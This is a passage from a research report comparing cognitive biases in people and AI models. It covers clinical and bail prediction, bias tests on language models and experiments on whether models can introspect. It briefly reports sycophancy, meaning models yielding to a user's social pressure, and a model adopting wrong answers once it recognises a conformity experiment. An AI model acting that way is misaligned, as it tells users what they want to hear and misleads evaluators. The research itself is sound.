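| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
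| Values of shapes in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | Not given |

The copied formula keeps the expert's typical weights, including any mistaken ones, but applies them the same way every time. It beat the expert in all five studies, as one would expect if inconsistency was making the experts less accurate. Random weights did about as well as the copied formula, so the experts' weights seem to have added little beyond whether each clue should raise or lower the prediction. Regression had a clear advantage only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where it could learn from a sample of 861 patients.

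Crude weights work because the exact weights often matter little. If *X* and *Y* are two unrelated clues on the same scale, the formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different clue. When clues simply add together like this, a much better reasoner with the same clues could improve only modestly on a crude formula. Large gains would have to come from finding better clues or more complicated patterns.

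People are good at finding relevant evidence, but they can combine it badly. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' own ratings of the features did predict survival.

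A correlation can't measure every kind of bias. If a professor rates every applicant ten points too high, the correlation with later success stays the same. A consistent error like this doesn't matter when a university only needs to rank its applicants, but it would matter if a builder underestimated every cost by a fifth. Dawes's results are therefore mainly evidence about noise and the weighting of clues.

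They also apply only when the expert and the formula use the same recorded information. An expert may know something that the formula leaves out, such as a student's illness during an exam. In medicine, the few direct comparisons have rarely found diagnostic formulas to be better than doctors' judgment. Often one of the two misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, so neither is simply more accurate.

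### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a machine-learning program with judges deciding whether to jail or release defendants between arrest and trial. The decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a crime before trial. The program learned to make this prediction from records of past cases.

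According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, which summarizes the 2017 version of the study, using the program's predictions to choose which defendants to jail could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 percent and other crimes by 11.1 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, courts could jail 42.0 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. These are estimates of what would have happened, since the program made no actual bail decisions.

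The estimates are hard to make because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing judges who received similar cases but differed in leniency. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants out of 100 and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can let the program choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. This method can't test the release of people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so estimates for them require further assumptions.

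Biases are also more likely to persist when people don't learn how their decisions turned out. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court, so unnecessary detentions remain hidden. In an experiment described in Yale Scientific, people consistently overestimated the risk that offenders would commit violent crimes. They lowered their predictions when told the outcomes, but kept overestimating the risk without feedback.

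The bail result doesn't show how much of the program's advantage came from lower bias. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since written with a colleague that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, which is noise. Judges also release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones, which suggests that they weigh the evidence badly. The program also learned from far more cases than any judge could remember, which is an advantage of scale. Judges who receive such predictions often override them, so a court may gain less than the estimates suggest.

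### Which biases fall with intelligence

The evidence is mixed on whether more intelligent people are less biased, so it gives only limited reason to expect a superintelligence to be nearly free of bias. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) ran seven studies and found many biases that had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, the conjunction effect from the Linda problem, framing effects (when the wording of a choice changes people's decisions), the sunk-cost effect (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) and myside bias (judging evidence by whether it favors one's own side).

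More able people did better on some other tasks. They were less likely to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable, and less prone to probability matching. If a light is red 70 percent of the time, the best strategy is to guess red every time and be right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess red on 70 percent of the trials and are right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

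*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that intelligence accounts for, which is only about 4 to 12 percent.

The design of a study can affect whether intelligence appears to protect people from bias. To test for framing, researchers can tell one group that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients and another that 400 of the 600 will die. Each person sees only one version, so even an intelligent person has no inconsistency to notice. Stanovich and West tested several classic biases this way and found that they had little relation to intelligence. When people see both versions, intelligence may help them notice that the two are equivalent. Much of the difficulty in avoiding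 a bias may therefore be noticing that it could be at work. A system that routinely reworded its questions and compared its answers could catch such errors without being more intelligent in other ways.

Later work questions how independent bias and intelligence are. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, records one attempt to repeat the 2008 research, in 2015, and classifies it as failed. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, argue that rationality might be part of the ability to solve new problems. According to *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, they combined three kinds of reasoning task, including conjunction problems, into one measure and found that it had a correlation of 0.56 with intelligence. Combining tasks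 removes much of the noise in each one, so the underlying relation may be stronger than single tests suggest, but a correlation of 0.56 still leaves more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

Intelligence may also make people more consistent without changing what they prefer. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that people with lower cognitive ability make more random errors in choices between gambles. In many of these experiments, random choices look like a taste for risk, so earlier researchers could have mistaken errors for a difference in preferences.

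### Errors that everyone shares

Comparing people can show how much an error reduces accuracy only if some of them avoid it. If every forecaster overlooked the same kind of evidence, Satopää and colleagues' model would classify this as missing information rather than a fault in reasoning. A machine that used that evidence might gain more accuracy than comparisons between people suggest. Human studies also don't measure errors that only machines make.

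The tasks in these studies were also unusually easy to score. The tournament analysis covered yes-or-no questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days, and most bias tests have an agreed correct answer. Nobody has the scored outcomes needed to tell how much removing bias would help with a task like choosing a scientific theory to work on for twenty years. It might help more, because feedback would come too late to correct a bad judgment, or less, if success depends mainly on having an idea that nobody else has had.

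Some outcomes may be impossible for anyone to predict well. A university dean complained to Dawes that a formula's correlation of 0.4 with students' later success was hardly better than the admissions committee's 0.2. Dawes replied that the formula explained 16 percent of the variation, against 4 percent for the committee, and asked why anyone thought the other 84 percent was predictable. Chance affects careers, and early success brings better colleagues and more success. A machine with more information about the students could predict some of the remaining variation, but not the part that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

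## Experiments on cognitive bias in AI models

Researchers can give language models the same bias tests they give people. Some of these tests work better on models, because a model can answer each wording of a question hundreds of times in separate sessions without remembering its earlier answers.

### How the experiments work

The usual design is a pair of prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. For example, both prompts might describe the same business decision, but only one mentions an irrelevant number. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant feature caused the shift. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the shift with this formula:

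*s* = *k* × (*T* − *C*) / (*n* − 1)

*C* is the average answer to the plain prompt, *T* is the average answer to the prompt with the added feature, and *n* is the number of options on the answer scale. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. If a model's average answer on an 11-option scale is 5 without a high anchor and 6.6 with one, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. A score of zero means the feature made no difference to the average answer, and a negative score means the answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

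Among the early results Kraishan recounts, Binz and Schulz (2023) found that the language model GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic test questions. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that such errors had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 ways of running one anchoring test, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. Small changes in these choices can lead to different conclusions, so a single anchoring result is weak evidence by itself.

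### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

If human biases come from fast, intuitive thinking, a model that reasons for longer should be less biased. Kraishan tested this with 30 short decision scenarios, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families, and each reasoning model was paired with one that answered without reasoning. Kraishan varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens (fragments of text) and collected 12,350 responses.

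The reasoning models were no less biased than their partners. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger (95 percent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). If reasoning made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16 percent of the time (p = .157). Typical shifts were between 0.25 and 0.30, so a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these questions.

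The direction of the shifts was more surprising:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates toward an irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing plan because they chose it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation | Favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
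| Framing | Choose differently when the wording changes | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment tended in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five scenarios per bias, only the reversed framing effect was statistically reliable.

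A reversed score can mean that a model overcorrects, which is also an error. But Kraishan suggests that a model that chose the option with the highest average payoff would also get a reversed score on the loss-aversion scenarios. If so, the score counts some correct answers as bias, and a reasoning model that calculated payoffs more carefully would look worse than the model it is paired with.

The models also did less reasoning than the limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620 tokens at any setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever its reasoning was on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and averaged between 1,000 and 1,700 tokens. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model reasons for hours. The models tested are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

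Other experiments also found that biases persisted when models reasoned before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly an option's position affected the choices of four small models. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first made the effect several times larger in three and reversed its direction in the fourth. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports strong anchoring in a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, at a high reasoning setting. The model tended to give higher estimates when the question mentioned a high threshold than when it mentioned a low one.

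### Model size and training

The largest of these studies, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), covers 45 models and 2.8 million responses. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, then varied the details and the amount of guidance in each prompt. The average rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

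Larger models gave a smaller share of biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell from 57.3 percent with half a billion parameters to 38.9 percent with 7 billion and 30.6 percent with 32 billion. The 72-billion-parameter version did no better than the 32-billion one.

Knipper and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason clearly helped only with framing. However, the benefit appears wider in at least one of their comparisons. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave fewer biased answers than the equally large Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, averaging 20.0 percent against 30.6 percent. But GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, did almost exactly as well as o4-mini, so a model can reach the lowest rate in the study without long reasoning.

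The two studies count different things, which may explain why this result appears to conflict with Kraishan's. Knipper and colleagues count only answers biased in the same direction as people's, so a model that overcorrects is counted as unbiased. Reasoning models also receive extra training, which may change their answers even when they reason very little.

Some of the scoring is open to dispute. In one example, a person meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a dress shirt, and has to say which is the therapist. The researchers count choosing the person in the dress shirt as bias because they treat the two as equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about someone's job, so a good reasoner might make the same choice. Models gave many answers that were scored as biased in this category (representativeness), and some of those answers may have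 been reasonable inferences.

### Human errors that models avoid

Models do much better than people on several classic tests. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models the same questions as a large human sample. On a probability-matching task, every model chose the best strategy, always guessing the more likely outcome, but only 30 percent of the people did. The people showed 16 bias effects, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them.

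In that study, Zhang and Ma gave the models each person's earlier survey answers and asked them to respond as that person would. This should have made humanlike errors more likely, so it is notable that the models made so few. But this setup also means the results may not match how the models answer in ordinary use.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested mainly one model, gpt-oss-120B, and compared its results with published human results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a further comparison, by Imannezhad and colleagues, of how often GPT-5 and people judge a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone. The main comparisons are:

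| Test | People | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier outcome | 30% | Every model | Zhang and Ma |
| Refuse a vaccine in a test of omission bias (preferring harm from inaction) | About 45% | 0.2–9.4% | Zhang and Ma |
| Judge a combination more probable than one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% | Jhang, citing Imannezhad and colleagues |
| Extra willingness to continue a project after spending money on it | About 35 points | About 0 | Bose |
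| Agree with a group that is plainly wrong | About 37% | About 0% | Bose |

The human figures in the last two rows come from earlier studies, so those comparisons are less exact. A model may also do well because its training data described the test. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier models made on the classic tests, but those tests and their answers appear in many textbooks.

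Jhang reduced this problem by writing many new questions, and tested models from 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One set of questions concerned base rates. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is

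(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3 percent

People often neglect the base rate and give a figure that is much too high, but the models' answers were almost exactly right. Presentation still affected weaker models. In a small pilot that put the numbers into a story, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30.

Gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet and Flash also showed no ordinary hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. When the models were told the outcome and asked to set it aside, they rated it slightly *less* likely than before. This is a small shift in the opposite direction from people's, like most of those Kraishan measured. Jhang also found no clear effect of labeling an option as the default, although advice from an informed adviser changed the models' judgments considerably.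 None of the three models is its maker's strongest.

### Anchoring and what a model knows

Anchoring is the human bias that appears most often in these experiments, but its strength depends heavily on whether the model already knows the answer. Bose used an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and 1 when the estimate moves all the way with it. People average about 0.49. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on well-known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, where it more or less repeated the anchor.

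Repeating the anchor may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information about the quantity. The model lacked the intermediate human response, in which partial knowledge and an anchor both influence the estimate, but Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge.

Some models can also look unbiased because they know the answer. Zhang and Ma mentioned an anchor and then asked how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores an anchor because it remembers the answer has an advantage in memory, which is a scale advantage, but it may not reason any better than a person.

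A model's susceptibility to anchoring depends on more than its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

Anchoring also occurs when the number is plainly irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts an experiment in which random numbers influenced the sentences that legal professionals proposed. An AI decision model called Jev read the total of two dice and then a description of a shoplifting case. It proposed an average sentence of 6.34 months when the total was 2 and 6.81 months when it was 12. The difference is only about 7 percent, but with 500 responses for each total, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

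A larger practical problem may arise when models grade work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a note that included an earlier score lowered seven of eight models' grades. The note also presented the work as a revision, so the score may not be the whole cause.

### Errors that take a different form in models

Tests designed for human biases can miss errors that are more typical of models, such as sensitivity to the order of options. People show order effects too, but those in models can be extreme. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on opinion questions with several answers. The models chose the first answer 77 to 79 percent of the time, against 37 percent expected by chance. When the models compared two items, the order determined the choice in 30 to 66 percent of cases.

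If a model prefers whichever of two reports comes first, a program that can run the comparison twice can easily remove this bias. It swaps the reports the second time and records a tie if the model picks a different one.

Changes of wording are harder to handle because a question can be worded in many ways. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting problem in which anyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B survive only if enough others do too. One version emphasized that A is safe for the individual, and the other emphasized that everyone survives if most people choose B. The models chose B 4.3 percent of the time in the first version and 68.8 percent in the second.

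The two versions have the same consequences, except possibly when the vote is exactly tied. Either choice can be defended, but a model that switches between them because of the wording is not applying a consistent standard. Wang and Zhang did not test people on the problem, so their result doesn't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

Another experiment compared AI models with humans in a game where participants spent points to uncover hidden prizes before choosing a basket. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, misleading hints influenced the 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, more than they influenced people.

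Models' sycophancy toward their users is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be real evidence. If a manager suggests a price of $40, a good adviser might move toward $40 because the manager may know something about the market. Moving further because the manager is important would be a response to social pressure. An experiment that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would therefore penalize a model for learning from its user. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) separates the influence of evidence from that of social pressure in an experiment on price recommendations.

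### Instructions and other remedies

Telling a model to avoid bias does not reliably work. Huang and colleagues found that debiasing instructions made choices much less dependent on the order of options, an improvement of 40.5 percentage points on their measure, but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment tasks, such as those involving anchors and sunk costs.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility. This made the models' answers somewhat more rational, but combining the instruction with useful information did not reduce bias. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced most biases but made models more likely to blame people's character for their behavior.

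Asking for several estimates also has mixed effects. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them. In one test, Jhang told the model that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100 percent. Compared with a single estimate, averaging five increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. The model writes all five estimates in one response, so they are not independent, and averaging them doesn't reduce noise as it usually would.

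A narrower instruction may be more useful. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring decreased in all five scenarios that tested it. The reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Huang and colleagues compared the activity that biased and debiased prompts produced in two models and subtracted the difference while the models answered. This reduced bias by 26 to 32 percent. But changing the activity in random directions worked almost as well, so the method may not have found the specific source of the bias. In Qwen2.5-72B, the change that reduced judgment biases also lowered scores on other tasks by 19 points. A system that could edit itself would face the same difficulty if the processes behind a bias also helped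 it with other tasks.

### Where the biases come from

AI models acquire some cognitive biases by imitating mistakes in human writing. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy a reported choice without considering what it means. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice is not evidence that people prefer Tenits, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favored Tenits, about as strongly as when they were told that people had given up money to get them.

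The models also copied behavior from unreliable evidence. They became more averse to losses after reading that people in an experiment had behaved that way, and the effect was almost the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

Even research that calls loss aversion a bias made GPT-4o more loss-averse. Without a paper to read, the model gave losses 1.09 times the weight of equal gains. This rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported a figure of 1.96 for humans. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have been following instructions. The experiments also tested only text in the prompt, and text in a model's training data may affect it differently.

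Models can also produce a bias because they recognize what an experiment is supposed to show. When Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a line-matching task in which five other participants had given the same wrong answer, it never agreed with them. When the prompt described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, it agreed 83 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models. A test that reveals its purpose may therefore measure what a model knows about human behavior.

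Models have learned a good deal about human biases. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) used models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 to simulate 1,100 people making decisions with a chatbot, and the simulations reproduced the people's biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), however, GPT-4.1 matched human behavior more closely than the newer GPT-5 models did.

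Later training may also be a source of bias. Bini and colleagues found opposite trends for beliefs and preferences in models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. But on six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, Claude 3 Opus gave four human-like answers and the older Claude 2 gave one. They suggest, without having tested either explanation, that larger models are better at finding statistical truths and that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human.

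### Whether current models have fewer biases

Current models can fairly be called less biased than people on textbook problems with a calculable answer, but not in judgment generally, because their answers can change with the order of the options or the wording of the question. The classic tests also favor machines because they became famous for errors that people make, so a machine that made just as many errors of other kinds would still look less biased. A fair comparison would also include tests designed around the errors of models.

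Even a fair count of biases would not show how much they reduce accuracy. A model that always prefers the first of two equally good options chooses no worse as a result, while a small error in estimating risk could be expensive if the model makes a million loan decisions. Measuring the loss of accuracy requires tasks with known outcomes, like the forecasting tournaments used to study people.

Later models will probably inherit some biases from the human text they are trained on, but this training doesn't determine how much bias will remain. The text contains corrections as well as mistakes, and developers can reward correct answers wherever they can check them. Biases should therefore last longest where answers are hard to check, as in long-term plans or questions of value. Human approval may be the only available reward there, and it can favor answers that reflect the evaluators' biases.

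The trend in models' preferences is hard to extrapolate. Bini and colleagues found that preferences were becoming more human-like in models from 2023 and 2024, but most of the newer models that Kraishan tested leaned away from human loss aversion and framing. The studies used different questions, so this may not be a real change of direction. If it is, developers who remove a human bias from a later model might still have to check that they haven't trained in the opposite one.

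## Experiments on whether AI models can inspect themselves

A system that could observe its own reasoning might catch biases that its developers had missed. People can observe their own reasoning to some extent, but in experiments they often explain their choices incorrectly without realizing it.

### How well people explain their choices

According to *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, the classic work on the subject is the 1977 article "Telling more than we can know" by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people often infer the causes of their behavior much as an onlooker would, so they can sincerely name causes that had no effect.

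Later experimenters used a card trick to test people's explanations of their choices. Participants saw 15 pairs of female faces, chose the more attractive face in each, and explained their choice while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been their original reasons. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists similar results for consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

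*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behavior that participants detect some swaps without reporting them. An experiment that relies only on what people say can therefore underestimate what they detect, and the same problem arises with AI models.

### Three ways for a network to examine itself

A neural network could learn about itself by reading its code and parameter files, by analyzing its activity with researchers' tools, or by reporting its internal states directly. Only direct reporting counts as introspective access.

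Reading the files of ordinary software, including the scaffold that some agents read and edit, shows how it works. Reading a learned network's code reveals much less, because the code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and training doesn't change it. The network's parameters hold what it has learned. OLMo 3 32B, an open model that researchers have used in these experiments, has about 32 billion of them. Reading one per second would take about 1,000 years, and a single parameter by itself reveals almost nothing about what the network will do.

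Interpretability tools usually examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The network computes them in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's own answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them without changing the text, and asked the model which sentence they had chosen. Random guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

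| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the activations contained the answer but the model could not report it. Similarly, in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), probes recovered information about an alteration even when the models' verbal reports were unreliable.

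The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because Rubin and colleagues trained it on 288 examples with the correct answers and gave the model none. A probe also detects only what it has been trained to detect. A system that could report its states directly would not need a fault specified in advance or labeled examples of it.

### How concept injection works

Researchers can't test direct reports just by asking a model what it is thinking. Models have read many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey avoids this problem with concept injection, which places a known state inside the model and then asks about it:

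1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records the activations at one layer just before the model answers.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for many other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
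4. On some trials, the researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer as the model reads the question and answers. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
5. A second AI model grades the answer. To succeed, the first model must answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly.

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations. If they were (2, 5, 1) for "bread" and (1, 5, 3) on average for other words, the vector would be (1, 0, −2). At strength 2, the researcher would add (2, 0, −4). In OLMo 3 32B, each vector has 5,120 numbers.

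The order of events in the fifth step matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own words. In one trial, which Lindsey does not count as a success, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. They never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, so their true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 percent, and lucky guessing can't explain the successes.

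Some failures came from injections too weak for the model to report, and others from injections so strong that the concept took over the answer. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another case, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting any injected thought but then added that the ocean remained calm.

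The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may perform differently.

### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection to a two-stage mechanism in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, activity patterns they call gates make the model answer that it detects nothing. In the layers soon after the injection, other patterns, called evidence carriers, respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress the gates, which lets the model answer yes. The model names the concept through a largely separate mechanism in later layers.

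The models could tell injections from controls only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo gained the ability from preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to favor the better one. Training only on good answers did not produce the ability. Rubin and colleagues' base model could locate an altered sentence without any such training, so the two tasks may depend on different abilities.

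Training can also make a model less willing to report what it detects. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They then trained a single vector that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms.

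The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't contain information about whether an injection has taken place. That information must already have been available in the network, and the vector changed how the model used it. Even so, the higher rate may not reflect an ability the model normally uses. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, avoid models trained for the task because such training may give a model a special mechanism instead of revealing a general capacity.

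### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Models often notice that a concept has been injected but name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7 percent. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer.

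The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may correctly sense that something has affected their thinking and then make up an explanation of what it was.

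Some of the claimed detections probably reflect suggestibility. At the layer where Qwen detected most injections, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of answers at one injection strength. At the same strength, it agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate for its own injections was still higher than this, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the whole effect.

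*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models have some information about the content of injected concepts. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B early in a conversation and removed it before asking whether one had been injected. The model's probability of answering yes was only 0.3 percent. It rose to 39.9 percent when the model first read a document explaining how a language model could introspect, compared with 0.8 percent when there was no injection.

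Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information. In the best condition, they recovered 1.66 bits, roughly enough to narrow nine candidates to three. But they took this reading from an intermediate layer, using a tool that converts activations into predicted words, and the signal weakened before it reached the model's output. The result is therefore better evidence of what the network contained than of what the model could report.

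Lederman and Mahowald also object that injecting a concept makes its name more likely to appear in an answer even if the model has not recognized anything. This experiment doesn't clearly separate that effect from recognition. The document's benefit was not general, since it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

### Rival explanations

An injection might simply make a model less sure of its usual answers. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a model normally gives a confident "no" when asked about injected thoughts, so any loss of confidence moves it toward "yes". Lindsey tested for this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

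The post replies that counting answers can hide a large change in the odds of "yes". Suppose an injection multiplies those odds by 1,000 for every question. If a model's odds of agreeing that the Earth is flat start at 1 to 1,000,000, they rise only to 1 to 1,000, and the model still almost always says no. If its odds of reporting an injected thought start at 1 to 100, they rise to 10 to 1, and it usually says yes. In 14 open models, the underlying shift toward "yes" was on average about as large for questions about unrelated facts as for questions about injected thoughts.

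Injecting "oceans" did not make any model significantly more likely to report a thought about oceans than injecting an unrelated concept did. A model that detects disturbances without identifying them would also produce this result. Individual models varied widely, and the author acknowledges that some follow-up results were mixed.

Asking a model where an injection happened avoids most of the difficulty with yes-or-no questions. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position. When there was an injection, three small models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. The researchers read each answer from the first word the model would produce, so the model could not have used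 its own earlier words as a clue.

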